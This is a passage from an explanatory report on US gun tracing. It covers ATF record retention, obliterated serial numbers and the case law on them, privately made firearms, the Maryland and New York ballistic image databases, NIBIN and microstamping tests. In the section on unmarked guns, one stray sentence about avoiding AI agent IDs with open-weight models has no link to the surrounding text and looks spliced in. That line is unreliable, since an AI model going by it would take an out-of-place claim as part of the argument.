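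ATF has blamed earlier, smaller cuts for delays in tracing. Giffords' *The Trump Administration Is Making It Harder to Solve Gun Crimes* warns that the deeper cuts proposed in 2025 would make the delays worse, and notes that a routine trace already takes nearly two weeks, while ATF aims for one week. But tracing was slow before these proposals, with an average of 16 days in 2021. Demand for traces is also growing, and 14 states now have laws to ensure that police trace the crime guns they recover.

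ATF's May 2026 proposal to limit how long records are kept to 20 or 30 years could have a more lasting effect. Dealers had to keep sales records permanently until 1985, then for 20 years, and permanently again from 2022. Throughout this time, ATF kept closed dealers' records indefinitely. ATF wants the limit to apply to both sets of records, partly to ease concern that it has built or will build a register. Makers and importers would still have to keep permanent records of the guns they made or imported.

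ATF defends the change by pointing out that few traces failed under the old 20-year rule for dealers. In fiscal 2021, for example, it closed 1,349 of 528,058 traces because a licensee had destroyed records more than 20 years old. That figure is a poor guide to the new proposal because ATF's own archive was still intact then. In 2025 about 50,900 traces used closed dealers' records more than 20 years old, nearly as many as all the successful traces that relied on records of that age. Most of the risk therefore comes from the plan to destroy ATF's own copies.

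A 20-year limit would not end all of those traces at once. For closed dealers' records, the period would start when ATF received them, so the record of a 1995 sale could stay in the archive for years if the dealer closed recently. A 30-year limit would also save more traces than the almost 10,000 a year that ATF estimates. That estimate appears to count only records between 25 and 30 years old. ATF's figures for fiscal 2024 show about 20,500 successful traces that used records between 20 and 30 years old.

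Public comments on the proposal closed on 4 August 2026, and it was still a proposal in late September. In November, a House Oversight hearing examined ATF's record retention and its effect on gun owners' privacy (Knighton, 2026, *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning Facts*).

A bill in the House, H.R. 563, would require ATF to destroy all records from dealers that have closed, whatever the records' age. The centre has used those records in nearly half of recent traces, so the bill would probably damage tracing far more than either version of ATF's rule. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

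## Guns whose serial numbers were removed or never existed

The tracing centre cannot use even complete sales records without a serial number to look up. Some guns had a number that somebody removed. Others never had one, often because their owners built them from parts that federal law did not treat as firearms.

### Removed numbers and what laboratories can recover

According to ATF, 2.5% of trace requests between 2017 and 2021, or 48,601 guns, failed because the serial number was partial or removed. This is the best recent national figure for how often a damaged number prevents a trace, but it is a less reliable measure of how often people remove numbers. Some of the numbers may have worn away, or an officer may have copied down only part of one. The count also excludes guns that ATF traced after a laboratory restored the number.

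Applying a serial number to a gun often deforms the metal or plastic for a short distance below the visible characters, according to OSAC (2023), a forensic standards body. If some of that deformed material remains after the number is removed, an examiner may be able to make the number visible again. The Sacramento County District Attorney's *Comparative Evidence Unit*, a guide to the office's crime laboratory, describes magnetic methods, which leave the gun intact, and chemical etching, which does not. Success depends partly on what the gun is made of, according to *Performance Evaluation and Utility Assessment of Magneto-Optical Sensor Technology*, an assessment of one newer technique.

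It is harder to establish how often restoration works. ATF's tracing centre runs an Obliterated Serial Number Program, but ATF's fact sheet gives neither the number of guns it examines nor the share it identifies. Without a success rate, readers cannot work out from the 2.5% figure how many guns had their numbers removed. Suppose all 48,601 failures involved deliberately removed numbers. If laboratories restored one removed number in ten, and ATF then traced those guns, about 2.8% of the guns submitted would have had their numbers removed. If laboratories restored half, the share would be about 5%.

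Removing a serial number may leave toolmarks that an examiner can match to a suspect's tool, which can be useful evidence even if nobody restores the number. OSAC therefore instructs laboratories that want to preserve those marks to take a cast before they start restoring the number.

Removal can also be a sign of trafficking. A straw purchaser has a reason to remove the number, because a trace would end with the purchaser's name. Preliminary research in the 1990s found that a high percentage of crime guns with obliterated numbers had been sold by licensed dealers in multiple sales and then trafficked. This finding covers only guns the researchers could identify, which may not have been typical. ATF's *Youth Crime Gun Interdiction Initiative*, a report on traces from 1999, counted guns with obliterated numbers separately, and the agency still uses data from its restoration programme to look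 for trafficking.

### The possession offence in court

Section 922(k) of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to possess a gun with a removed, obliterated or altered serial number. Prosecutors generally have to show that the possessor knew about the tampering, but they do not have to find the first retail buyer or prove who did it. The law is of little help when police find a gun with nobody near it, and it may add little when the possessor already faces a more serious charge.

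Randy Price, the defendant in the leading case, was also charged with possessing a gun as a felon. He challenged both charges under *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, the 2022 decision in which the Supreme Court required gun laws to fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. In *United States v. Price* (2022), a judge in the Southern District of West Virginia upheld the ban on felons having guns but found section 922(k) unconstitutional. Congress did not require serial numbers on all new guns until 1968, so the government had trouble finding a close equivalent from the founding era.

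The Fourth Circuit (2024), with all its judges taking part, reversed that decision. It reasoned that guns with removed serial numbers are not in common use for lawful purposes, so the Second Amendment does not protect them. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Price's appeal.

Two more federal appeals courts have since upheld the law. The Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Gomez* (2025) also rests on the finding that guns with obliterated serial numbers are not commonly used for lawful purposes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Second Circuit Upholds Firearm Serial Number Obliteration Law* (2025). In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Reyna* (2026), Judge Diane Sykes accepted that modern serial numbers have no direct historical counterpart. But she found the law similar enough to early rules for marking, listing and inspecting guns for military service, according to Bloomberg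 Law's *Ban on Firearms With Obliterated Serial Numbers Upheld on Appeal* (2026).

The difference could matter beyond this offence. A court can hold that nobody needs a defaced gun for a lawful purpose without deciding whether the government may require serial numbers. A historical tradition of marking and inspecting guns would support that requirement as well.

The sales records used to trace serial numbers now face a legal challenge. In *United States v. Deare*, decided on 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that the Second Amendment covers gun sales and sent a challenge to dealer licensing and the related record-keeping rules back to the district court. The decision did not strike down those rules, and the district court may uphold them again because it had already concluded that they fit the historical tradition of gun regulation. If the defendant eventually wins, a gun sold in the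 states the Fifth Circuit covers could have a legible serial number but no sales record.

### How guns came to be made without numbers

A privately made firearm, or ghost gun, is a gun assembled by someone without a maker's licence, often with no serial number. Such guns became common partly because of how federal law defines a firearm. The Gun Control Act covers a weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also covers the frame or receiver of such a weapon. A barrel or trigger on its own does not count, so the Act's coverage of gun parts depends on when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a frame or receiver.

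Companies sold unfinished frames, alone or in kits with the other parts. ATF had long treated many of these products as not yet firearms, so the seller needed no licence and did not have to mark the part, check the buyer's background or record the sale. The buyer finished the gun at home, and federal law generally allows people to make a gun for their own use without a licence or a serial number. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Motion in Case Challenging ATF’s Frame and Receiver Rule* (2026) still defends the older reading and describes unfinished frames as non-functional objects that could become firearms only through further manufacturing.

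The first privately made firearms that police noticed were mostly pistols made from kits. Police now increasingly find guns made with 3D printers, according to ATF's January 2025 analysis, *Privately Made Firearms*. People who print a frame do not need to deal with a frame seller.

Some of these guns have duplicate or counterfeit markings, which can be worse than having none. ATF warns that police may mistake these markings for a real serial number and follow false leads.

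Without a usable serial number, investigators have to find a gun's maker by means other than tracing. In Columbus, Ohio, police investigating extremist social media posts by current and former National Guard members noticed two people who seemed to be making and distributing guns. In March 2022, officers with a search warrant found a 3D printer and several privately made firearms in one suspect's home. The suspect admitted selling at least four finished guns and six receivers.

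### How many unmarked guns police recover

Police can still submit a gun with no serial number to the tracing centre, but the centre usually only counts it. It counted 92,702 suspected privately made firearms between 2017 and 2023.

ATF's total includes conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. They cannot fire a bullet by themselves, but federal law classifies them as machine guns. ATF gives separate figures for them starting in 2019, and the trend is different when they are excluded.

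| Year | All suspected privately made firearms | Conversion devices | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | not given | not given |
| 2018 | 2,648 | not given | not given |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

Everytown puts privately made firearms at 4% of traced crime guns over the seven years. It appears to have compared them only with guns that ATF traced to a dealer's sale. In *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces*, an article on a gun-rights site, Weingarten (2025) compares them with all traces and gets 3.2%. These averages cover a period in which the share grew quickly, from about 0.5% of trace requests in 2017 to 4.2% in 2021 and, according to Weingarten, 5.4% in 2023.

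The true share of crime guns without serial numbers is probably higher than reported. Police have little to gain from submitting a gun that the centre cannot trace, and ATF believes that agencies have recovered many more of these guns than they have reported.

Part of the growth also came from better reporting. In September 2020 ATF explained to every user of its online system how to identify and submit these guns, and the count more than doubled the next year. One category can distort the figures considerably. North Dakota police submitted 17 privately made firearms from 2017 to 2021 and 998 in the following two years. ATF lists 980 conversion devices from the state, which must account for nearly all of the increase and could have come from a single large seizure.

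People found with unmarked guns tend to be younger than people found with traced guns in general. Between 2017 and 2021, about 33% of those with unmarked guns whose age police recorded were under 25, compared with 27% overall. The share for unmarked guns rose to 39% in 2022 and 2023. This is consistent with some buyers using kits to avoid dealers, who cannot legally sell handguns to anyone under 21.

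About 6% of the 92,702 submissions involved a homicide, an attempted homicide or another violent crime. Weingarten argues that the danger is small because privately made firearms were associated with only 1.5% of gun homicides over the period. That figure is probably too low, since it includes a killing only if police recovered the gun, recognised it as privately made and submitted it.

### The 2022 rule and its challengers

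An ATF rule that took effect on 24 August 2022 changed the agency's definitions to treat certain kits and partly finished frames as firearms if someone could readily turn them into working ones. Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) explains that companies that make these products must get a licence, put serial numbers on them and run background checks on buyers. A licensed dealer who takes in a privately made firearm must also mark and record it, so some guns can get a serial number long after they are made. The rule does not require people who make a gun for their own use to put a number on it.

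Makers and gun-rights groups sued, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against ATF in *VanDerStok v. Garland* (2023). The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. It held that the rule was within ATF's authority because at least some kits and unfinished frames meet the Gun Control Act's definition of a firearm. The Court did not consider whether the rule was constitutional.

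The Second Amendment Foundation and Defense Distributed, a company that makes some of the products, then took that question back to a Texas district court. On 17 August 2026, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in their favour. He found that the rule violates the Second Amendment by restricting access to the parts people need to make their own guns, which Americans have done since the founding. He also found the rule too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment. Everytown's legal arm called the decision "egregiously wrong" and said no one has a right to buy an untraceable kit without a background check.

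The complaint that "readily" is vague is partly fair, because the word describes a matter of degree and a seller who misjudges it may commit a crime. But a more precise standard would also show sellers exactly how much work to leave undone to avoid the rule.

The ruling has a limited effect for now, and even NRA-ILA, which welcomed it, called the win "narrow but important". According to All3DP's *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means for New York’s 3D Printer Gun*, a trade press article, the ruling protects Defense Distributed and the foundation's current and future members, and only for a few of the company's frames and kit components. Customers may be able to gain protection by joining the foundation. The rule, which the Trump administration had defended in court, otherwise still applies.

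California and Giffords had sued because they thought the rule too weak. ATF treats a partly finished receiver for an AR-15-type rifle as a firearm only if the seller includes tools or jigs (guides for finishing the part), which customers can buy separately. A district judge found this interpretation arbitrary in February 2024. But a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel dismissed the case on 21 August 2026 because California and Giffords had not shown that ATF's approach harmed them (Stempel, 2026, *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords ‘ghost guns’ challenge*). The panel did not endorse the approach, but under it, these receivers still don't count as firearms if sold without tools or jigs.

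### State laws on unmarked guns and parts

By January 2025, at least 17 states and the District of Columbia had laws on privately made firearms, according to ATF. Colorado's law bans the possession and sale of guns, frames and kits without serial numbers. In April 2026, the Tenth Circuit rejected a lower court's reasoning for refusing to block the law, according to Bearing Arms' *Tenth Circuit Delivers Win for 2A Advocates Challenging Colorado Gun Control Law* (2026).

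California has extended its controls to other parts and to the means of making guns. Since January 2026, most sales of loose barrels have had to be made in person through a licensed dealer. From July 2027, buyers will generally have to pass an eligibility check, and dealers will have to send the state a record of each sale. The California Department of Justice's *New Laws Related to Ghost Guns, Firearm Manufacturing* (2025) mentions no serial number for barrels, so the records may help screen buyers more than they help police trace a recovered gun.

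California has also made it a misdemeanour to knowingly help someone make a gun unlawfully. People harmed by the unlawful distribution of digital files for making guns can sue the distributor. The law presumes that a person has distributed files unlawfully if they run a website that offers such files to unlicensed Californians and encourages people to share the files or use them to make guns. The presumption holds unless the defendant proves otherwise.

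### Whether recoveries fell after regulation

The national total barely changed between 2022 and 2023, after rising by 41% the year before. Excluding conversion devices, it fell by about 11% in the first full year of the federal rule. The fall may have been closer to 7%, because ATF's breakdown by type lists fewer conversion devices than its separate count does. A general drop in gun recoveries or tracing probably does not explain the fall, because the number of guns traced to a purchaser fell by less than 1%, according to figures Everytown took from ATF. Better reporting should have raised the count.

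The fall is therefore probably real, but it covers only one year, and the federal rule is not the only possible cause. Several states were tightening their own laws in the same years. Some people may have switched from kits to ordinary guns bought through straw purchasers, which would help tracing without necessarily reducing crime. Demand for home-built guns may also have fallen after the unusually high gun sales of 2020 and 2021.

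Many of the guns recovered in 2023 may also have come from kits sold before the rule took effect. Investigators could check this for a gun with a dealer's record by looking at the date of sale. An unmarked gun has no such record and therefore no time-to-crime, so the missing serial number makes it harder to evaluate the policy as well as to solve the case.

California's figures are also hard to interpret. Its average yearly count rose from about 4,200 in 2017–2021 to about 10,600 in 2022–2023. (ATF gives 5,218 for the earlier period, apparently because it divided a five-year total by four.) Its share of the national count fell from 55% to 39% because the average for the rest of the country grew faster, from about 3,400 to about 16,800. California's laws may have slowed growth in the state, or other states may have been catching up with a market and a reporting practice that started in California.

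A better test would separate kit guns from printed ones. The federal rule should have reduced the supply of kits first and had much less effect on people who print their own frames. In August 2024 ATF improved how its online system records printed guns, so later figures may allow that comparison.

### What police can learn from a missing number

Police can often charge a person caught with a gun whose serial number has been removed. A laboratory may recover the number, and the attempt to hide it gives investigators a reason to suspect trafficking. Removing a number therefore carries some risk, but the risk falls on whoever is caught with the gun, who may not be the person who removed the number.

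Police have fewer legal and investigative options when a gun never had a serial number. Section 922(k) does not apply to it, and someone who can legally own guns generally commits no federal crime by keeping one they made themselves. States such as Colorado have made possessing an unmarked gun a crime. Police there can charge the possessor, but they still cannot use the tracing system to find out who made or sold the gun, because the system never had a record of it. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can similarly avoid an agent ID by never having one issued.

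## The ballistic image databases of Maryland and New York

Police need the gun to read its serial number, so in 2000 Maryland and New York passed laws meant to let them identify a gun from the cartridge cases that shooters leave behind. The state police would store an image of a case fired from each new handgun before its sale and compare it with cases from later crime scenes. A match would identify the gun even if the shooter still had it.

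The idea dates back to at least 1935, when the firearms writer Hatcher described a federal bill that had nearly passed. It would have made manufacturers fire and keep a bullet from every handgun. Hatcher estimated that one examiner would need four or five years to compare a murder bullet with one year's output of 1,000 guns. By the 1990s, computers could do most of that sorting.

### From a test shot to a list of candidates

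When a gun fires, the firing pin dents the primer, the small cap in the base of the case that ignites the powder. The explosion throws the case back against the breech face, the metal surface behind it, which leaves its own pattern on the primer. The mechanism that pulls the case out of a pistol also scratches it. These marks come from small irregularities left when the parts were made, not from any design to identify the gun, and they can change as the gun wears.

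The states used the same type of imaging equipment as the federal government. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ National Integrated Ballistic Information* (2005), an audit of the federal system, explains how the equipment works. A technician photographs a cartridge case through an automated microscope. The software converts the image into a digital signature, compares it with stored signatures and ranks them by similarity. A technician reviews the closest matches, and a firearms examiner then compares the actual cases under a microscope to confirm a match.

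Searching ballistic images by similarity produces a ranked list even if the right gun isn't in the database, whereas looking up a serial number shows whether it is in the records.

Neither state kept buyers' names in its image database. Maryland recorded each gun's serial number and dealer, then destroyed the sales form, and New York sent the buyer's details to a separate agency. After a match, investigators would still have had to use sales records to identify the first retail buyer.

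### Maryland, 2000 to 2015

Maryland's law covered handguns shipped into the state after 1 October 2000. The manufacturer packed each handgun with a spent cartridge case in a sealed envelope, and the dealer sent the envelope to the state police when it sold the gun. Beretta estimated its cost at about $7 a gun.

By September 2004 Maryland's system had cost almost $2.6 million without producing a hit, and the police laboratory recommended suspending it. Police stopped imaging new cartridge cases in April 2007 and abandoned the image database the next year, according to the Maryland State Police's *Maryland Shell-Casing Reference Database* (2014). The images were so imprecise that a search sometimes returned hundreds of matches, according to Cox's 2015 Baltimore Sun article, *Md. ends gun ‘fingerprint’ database after 15 failed years*. The state sued the system's manufacturer for $1.9 million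 and settled for $390,000.

The law still required dealers to send in cases. By September 2014 police had 304,548 of them, and the state had funded eight technician posts that helped clear a backlog of about 50,000. Yearly figures in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2015) imply that no more than about 92,000 cases arrived before imaging stopped, so more than two-thirds of the collection never entered the image database. According to the Maryland General Assembly, the system was designed for about 300,000 cases over ten years, so it failed well before reaching capacity.

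The collection helped investigators 26 times, but each time they already suspected a particular gun. Laboratory staff found the envelope for that gun and compared the cartridge case inside with the evidence. Maryland police call these "back door" hits.

The first involved a 2004 killing outside a restaurant in Oxon Hill. Investigators believed that the suspect, Robert Garner, had used a gun his girlfriend had bought a month earlier, and the cartridge case stored in the database matched one from the scene. But police had already arrested and charged Garner, and the prosecution relied more on eyewitnesses and other evidence. Reason's *Baloney Ballistics* credits Maryland's system with at least one conviction, while Cox writes that it never solved a case. They are probably judging the same case differently.

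Maryland State Police calculated a hit rate of 0.0085%, or 26 hits from 304,548 samples, compared with 1.8% for the state's DNA database. This rate makes the programme look worse than it should, because most handguns are never used in a crime. The number of searches would be a better denominator. There were few searches, partly because officers had to take their evidence to a special facility. The state had to keep its images separate from the federal ones.

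In 2014 the police still saw potential in the programme. Guns that Maryland agencies traced in 2012 had first been sold almost 13 years earlier on average, so the oldest samples were only just reaching the typical age of a crime gun. But without a working image search, more time would mainly have produced more back door hits. Cox reports that nobody defended the programme at its 2015 repeal hearing. It had cost roughly $5 million by the time the repeal took effect on 1 October that year. Detectives still asked for help from the stored cartridge cases after the repeal, on three investigations in a single week.

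### New York, 2001 to 2012

New York's Combined Ballistic Identification System (CoBIS) covered handguns shipped into the state after 1 March 2001. According to the Maryland State Police, it ended with 380,833 samples, a backlog of 183,002 and two hits in 11 years. When Governor Andrew Cuomo proposed closing it in January 2012, the budget office said it had produced only a few matches, none of which had solved a crime, according to Newsday's *Critics Cuomo plan would hurt crime fighting* (2012). The state ended the programme that year.

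The cost is less certain. *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol*, an article on the gun-enthusiast site Cat Outdoors about an August 2026 federal letter to Congress, puts it at $30 million over 11 years. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, relying on Maryland's 2004 review, gave an annual cost of about $4 million, which would come to $44 million over 11 years. In 2012, state officials put the annual cost at about $1.2 million, or $13 million over 11 years, according to a New York Post report relayed by Firearms News. The $30 million figure is plausible but far from settled. Even at the lowest estimate, the state spent more than $6 million for each hit.

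Cuomo's budget office blamed the poor results on the number of crimes committed with guns that had been stolen or brought in illegally from other states. A gun first sold in another state would have been missing from the database. A stolen gun could have been in the database if a New York dealer had sold it new, but a match would have led to the theft victim.

### Why false candidates multiply

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied whether to build such a database for the whole country. *Feasibility of a National Reference Ballistic Image Database*, a chapter of its 2008 report, concluded that a database of all new and imported guns was "not advisable at this time". AFTE (2024), the professional association of firearm examiners, says it does not disagree with that conclusion.

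A database of new guns contains huge numbers of nearly identical guns, and their marks can look very similar. This similarity was the obstacle, rather than computing power. The committee estimated that 84 operators could process a million guns a year and that the images would take up about one terabyte.

A hypothetical example shows why the size of a database matters. Suppose police find a 9 mm cartridge case, and the gun that fired it is in the database. Every other 9 mm pistol in the database has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than that gun, and an examiner checks only the top ten candidates.

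| 9 mm pistols in the database | Wrong guns expected to rank above the right one | Chance that the right gun is in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | About 46% |
| 100,000 | 100 | Almost 0% |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows. There are simply more wrong guns that can beat the right one by chance.

If a database has N comparable guns and each wrong one has a probability p of outscoring the right one, about N × p wrong guns will rank above it. The committee calculated that for the right gun to rank in the top ten 90% of the time, p must be no more than about 6.2/N, or 0.000062 for 100,000 guns. In the committee's tests of a three-dimensional imaging method, the best value of p when all guns were pooled was 0.002, more than 30 times too high. Grouping the results in more favourable ways gave success rates of 50% to 90% for a database of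 100,000, but only for breech-face marks on one set of test guns.

Examiners could look further down the list, but the number they would have to check also grows. In one of the committee's less optimistic models, to be 90% sure of including the right gun they would have to check 20 candidates in a database of 1,000 guns, 190 in one of 10,000 and 1,900 in one of 100,000. The committee also quotes a 2002 assessment by De Kinder, who imagined a database of 400,000 guns, 30% of them 9 mm. If examiners had to check the top 1% of the 9 mm guns, they would have 1,200 cases to put under a microscope. (The quoted passage gives 120, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

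Filtering by calibre, firing-pin shape, date or region makes N smaller, but a popular model can still leave a very large group. The committee objected that performance fell when a database filled up with guns of the same type. It accepted research in which imaging found 70% to 95% of same-gun matches, and it avoided arguing that size alone makes ballistic imaging useless, because that argument would soon count against the federal network and even a large city's database. Better imaging could reduce p and make a larger database workable, which is one reason the committee thought the state databases were still valuable for research.

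### Problems that better software would not fix

The committee's formula for a confirmed match, like the formula for a successful trace, multiplies the chances of passing each step. Only one factor measures how well the software ranks candidates. The others depend on whether people collect the evidence, submit it, enter it, notice the right candidate and confirm it.

The sample cartridge cases supplied with a new gun had not always been fired from that gun. When police in Scottsdale, Arizona, bought a batch of new Glock pistols, examiners compared 15 of them with the cases in their boxes. Both cases matched for only two pistols, and one case matched for another two. The other 11 pistols appeared to have come with cases fired from different guns. Maryland police found a similar mix-up after recovering a Glock used in a crime, and reported that the company had since taken steps to fix the problem.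 A wrong sample would make it impossible to find a gun through the database, and could lead police to that gun's owner for a crime committed with another gun.

Ammunition was a more common difficulty, because the same gun can mark two brands of cartridge differently and criminals have no reason to choose the brand used in the factory test. The committee gave this more weight than deliberate evasion, such as replacing the firing pin, because a shooter can prevent a match without intending to.

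The databases also contained many guns that were unlikely to help. Revolvers keep their spent cases until the shooter removes them, and the gun police traced most often in Maryland was a Smith & Wesson .38 revolver.

### The federal network of crime-scene images

The federal government's National Integrated Ballistic Information Network (NIBIN) stores images of cartridge cases from crime scenes and from test shots of guns that police have recovered. Unlike the Maryland and New York databases, it includes no samples from new guns. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the 1986 law against a federal gun registry prevents NIBIN from linking ballistic images to guns and their private owners.

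By October 2004 NIBIN had 888,447 records and 10,622 hits, or about 1.2 hits for every 100 records. New York had entered almost 80,000 cases by about the same time. At the federal rate it would have had more than 900 hits, but it had none. The comparison is rough because the federal records included bullets, but that difference cannot explain such a large gap. The federal government spent $95.1 million on NIBIN from fiscal 2000 to 2004, or about $9,000 per hit, not counting the work of local laboratories.

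The network is now much larger. ATF's *Fact Sheet* on NIBIN, updated in June 2026, counts about 7.7 million pieces of evidence and 1.27 million leads since the network began. A lead is a possible link that a trained technician found by comparing images, while a hit is a link that an examiner confirmed using the physical evidence. In fiscal 2025, according to ATF, agencies added 623,142 pieces of evidence and generated 193,269 leads, about 31 for every 100 additions. Examiners confirmed only 3,849 hits that year, but they confirm a lead only when someone needs it, for example in court, so the low number does not show that most leads were wrong. Neither figure counts arrests or convictions.

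In a case in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, NIBIN linked four guns used in a triple homicide to several other shootings, according to The Marshall Project's *This Machine Could Prevent Gun Violence If Only Cops Used It* (2016). Investigators followed those leads to a witness who helped convict their main suspect.

The federal network probably did better mainly because of which guns it covered. Few new handguns are ever used in a crime, but a gun already fired in one shooting is much more likely to be used in another. Investigators also add and search evidence in the federal network in the same routine, whereas a search in Maryland or New York took a special trip. A federal lead connects two investigations that may each have witnesses, video or a suspect, while a match in a state database would often have led to someone who bought the gun years earlier and no longer had it.

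The federal approach cannot help with a gun's first known shooting because, as The Smoking Gun's *Why Does the Gun Industry Oppose Microstamping* points out, police have nothing to match until they have entered a cartridge case from an earlier incident. The approach also does not identify a buyer unless police recover the gun and trace its serial number.

Maryland police suggested combining the two approaches by adding their samples to NIBIN. Their agreement with ATF generally barred this, but it allowed them to enter a stored cartridge case once its gun became part of an investigation, for example after the owner reported it stolen. A narrower programme could have kept the envelopes and imaged only those cartridge cases, which would have kept guns with no known link to crime out of the database.

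New York's debate turned to microstamping, which would let police look up a deliberate code instead of searching through guns that leave similar marks. Michelle Schimel, a state legislator, proposed it. She opposed closing CoBIS, though she told Newsday that its results had disappointed her. She was wrong to object that NIBIN requires police to find the gun, since it can link cartridge cases from two shootings without one.

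## Microstamping: test results and the mandates that followed

California passed a law requiring microstamping in 2007, when New York was still running its image database. Nineteen years later, no gun maker sells a microstamping pistol in California, and the industry and its critics still disagree about whether makers are unable to build one or choose not to.

### The engraved firing pin and its two codes

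Mechanical engineers Todd Lizotte and Orest Ohar developed microstamping in the 1990s. According to The Smoking Gun, they were engraving logos on firing pins, so that gun makers could brand spent cases, when they realised that a unique code could help police. A laser cuts the code into the tip of the pin. When the pin strikes the primer, it leaves a mirror image of the code that an examiner can read under a microscope.

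Newer pins carry the code in two forms. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Microstamping Viability Report* (2024) describes a pin with eight characters (letters, digits and symbols) in two rows at its centre. The characters are surrounded by a gear code, a geometric pattern that software can translate into the same characters. Lizotte told the state that he engraved both in case one did not transfer completely.

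Even part of a code can greatly narrow a search. Suppose a state randomly assigns eight-character codes to a million pistols, using 30 different symbols. If an examiner can read only four characters, an average of about one wrong pistol will also match. With five characters, there will usually be no wrong matches. In the image databases, by contrast, 100,000 comparable guns could be enough to keep a search from finding the right one.

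Someone still has to keep a record of which pistol each code belongs to. New Jersey requires anyone seeking approval for a pistol to explain how they will maintain that record. Once investigators match a code to a pistol, the search becomes an ordinary trace, which usually ends with the first retail buyer.

The code is also engraved on the firing pin, not the frame. If somebody moves an engraved pin to a second pistol, the cartridge cases from that pistol will lead police to the buyer of the first. A careless gunsmith could cause the same error, much as the wrong sample cases in Glock's boxes caused errors in the image databases.

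### How often examiners could read the code

George Krivosta, a firearms examiner at the crime laboratory of Suffolk County, New York, published an early test in *NanoTag Markings From Another Perspective* (2006). In *What Micro Serialized Firing Pins Can Add to Firearm Identification* (2008), Howitt, Tulleners and Beddow of the University of California, Davis, reported on engraved firing pins in nine guns, six of them semi-automatic pistols. Lizotte and Ohar published their own results the same year.

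In the largest test, in 2012, Scott Chumbley of Iowa State University and colleagues fired 1,000 rounds through each of three 9 mm pistols, 100 from each of ten brands of ammunition. The US Department of Justice paid for the work. New Jersey organised a live-fire test of one pistol in August 2023.

| Test | Guns or cases | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krivosta, 2006 | 100 cases | All eight characters legible | 54% |
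| Howitt and colleagues, 2008 | Five centrefire pistols | Average share of characters that transferred | 76% to 95% |
| Howitt and colleagues, 2008 | One rimfire pistol | Average share of characters that transferred | 16% |
| Lizotte and Ohar, 2008 | A Colt and a Smith & Wesson | Code legible | 97% |
| Chumbley and colleagues, 2012 | Three 9 mm pistols, leaving out one lacquered brand of ammunition | All six characters legible | 98.1%, 94.2% and 73.7% |
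| New Jersey, 2023 | Ten cases from one .45 pistol | All eight characters legible | 10% |
| New Jersey, 2023 | The same ten cases | Gear code complete | 80% |

These rates are hard to compare because the testers counted different things, and Howitt's averages may describe performance similar to Krivosta's 54%. If each character of an eight-character code has a 95% chance of transferring, independently of the others, all eight will appear on only about 66% of cartridge cases. At 76% per character, the share of complete codes drops to about 11%.

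The rimfire result arose because a rimfire pin strikes the brass rim of the case, which is harder than the soft primer at the centre that the pin strikes in most pistols, and takes the code poorly. Lacquer on the ammunition also interferes with the marking. Of Chumbley's three pistols, the Hi-Point, a cheap model, produced the least legible codes. The Smoking Gun gives their legibility as 68% to 74%, and the lower figure probably includes the lacquered brand.

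Lizotte and Ohar, the inventors, were among Chumbley's co-authors, and they also founded TACLABS, which makes machines for engraving pins. Four of the other co-authors came from Iowa State, and another had retired from the Illinois State Police. New Jersey's officials acknowledged that the inventors' involvement raises questions of bias, but gave the study more weight than any other published one because it was recent and peer-reviewed. The inventors have helped produce most of the favourable evidence, which is common with a new technology and is a reason to want a test that doesn't involve them.

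Other evidence in favour is weaker. The Smoking Gun mentions at least seven California police departments that tried microstamping and found it worked. The International Association of Chiefs of Police endorsed it in 2008, but an endorsement is not evidence of how many codes an examiner could read.

### Whether the gear code and extra cases fill the gaps

In Chumbley's study, the Sig Sauer and the Hi-Point consistently left a visible gear code, but the Taurus did so very poorly or not at all. The researchers recorded only whether any of the code was visible. In a follow-up study, some of the same researchers examined 26 poorly stamped cases with a scanning electron microscope, which few crime laboratories own. They found that a full gear code "appears to be rare" and depends on the gun, a finding NSSF cites in a 2021 fact sheet.

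The follow-up paper suggested that if police could assume that ten cartridge cases came from one magazine, they could reconstruct the whole code from the parts legible on each. NSSF objects that attackers fire fewer than four shots on average.

New Jersey's results allow a rough check on how much a few extra cases would help. The state's examiner looked at ten of 50 cases from a Colt that had already fired more than 1,800 rounds: the first case, the last, three from a burst of rapid fire and five picked at random from the rest. The examiner could read 56 of the 80 characters on them, or 70%.

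The examiner read four of the eight characters on each of the three rapid-fire cases. Together the three cases yielded five characters, rather than the seven or so expected if the gaps were random, because mostly the same characters were missing each time. Across all ten cases, the examiner read two characters every time and one only three times. Ten cases from one pistol are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that a pin with a weak spot will keep failing to mark the same characters.

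The gear code did better in this test. It was complete on eight cases, including all three from the rapid fire. Pew Pew Tactical's *Federal Review Finds Microstamping Technology Isn't Reliable*, an article on a gun-enthusiast site, ignores this when it calls the test a 90% failure. (It also says that the state fired ten handguns, when it fired one.)

But New Jersey's test design favoured the technology. TACLABS supplied the pistol, and the examiners had the expected pattern before they looked at any cartridge cases. They estimated by eye how much of the gear code had transferred, and they did not have the company's software to translate it. Their test showed that this pin left recognisable marks after heavy use. In a real investigation, the examiner would have to identify the right pistol from an unknown case, which nobody attempted.

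### Removing or replacing the pin

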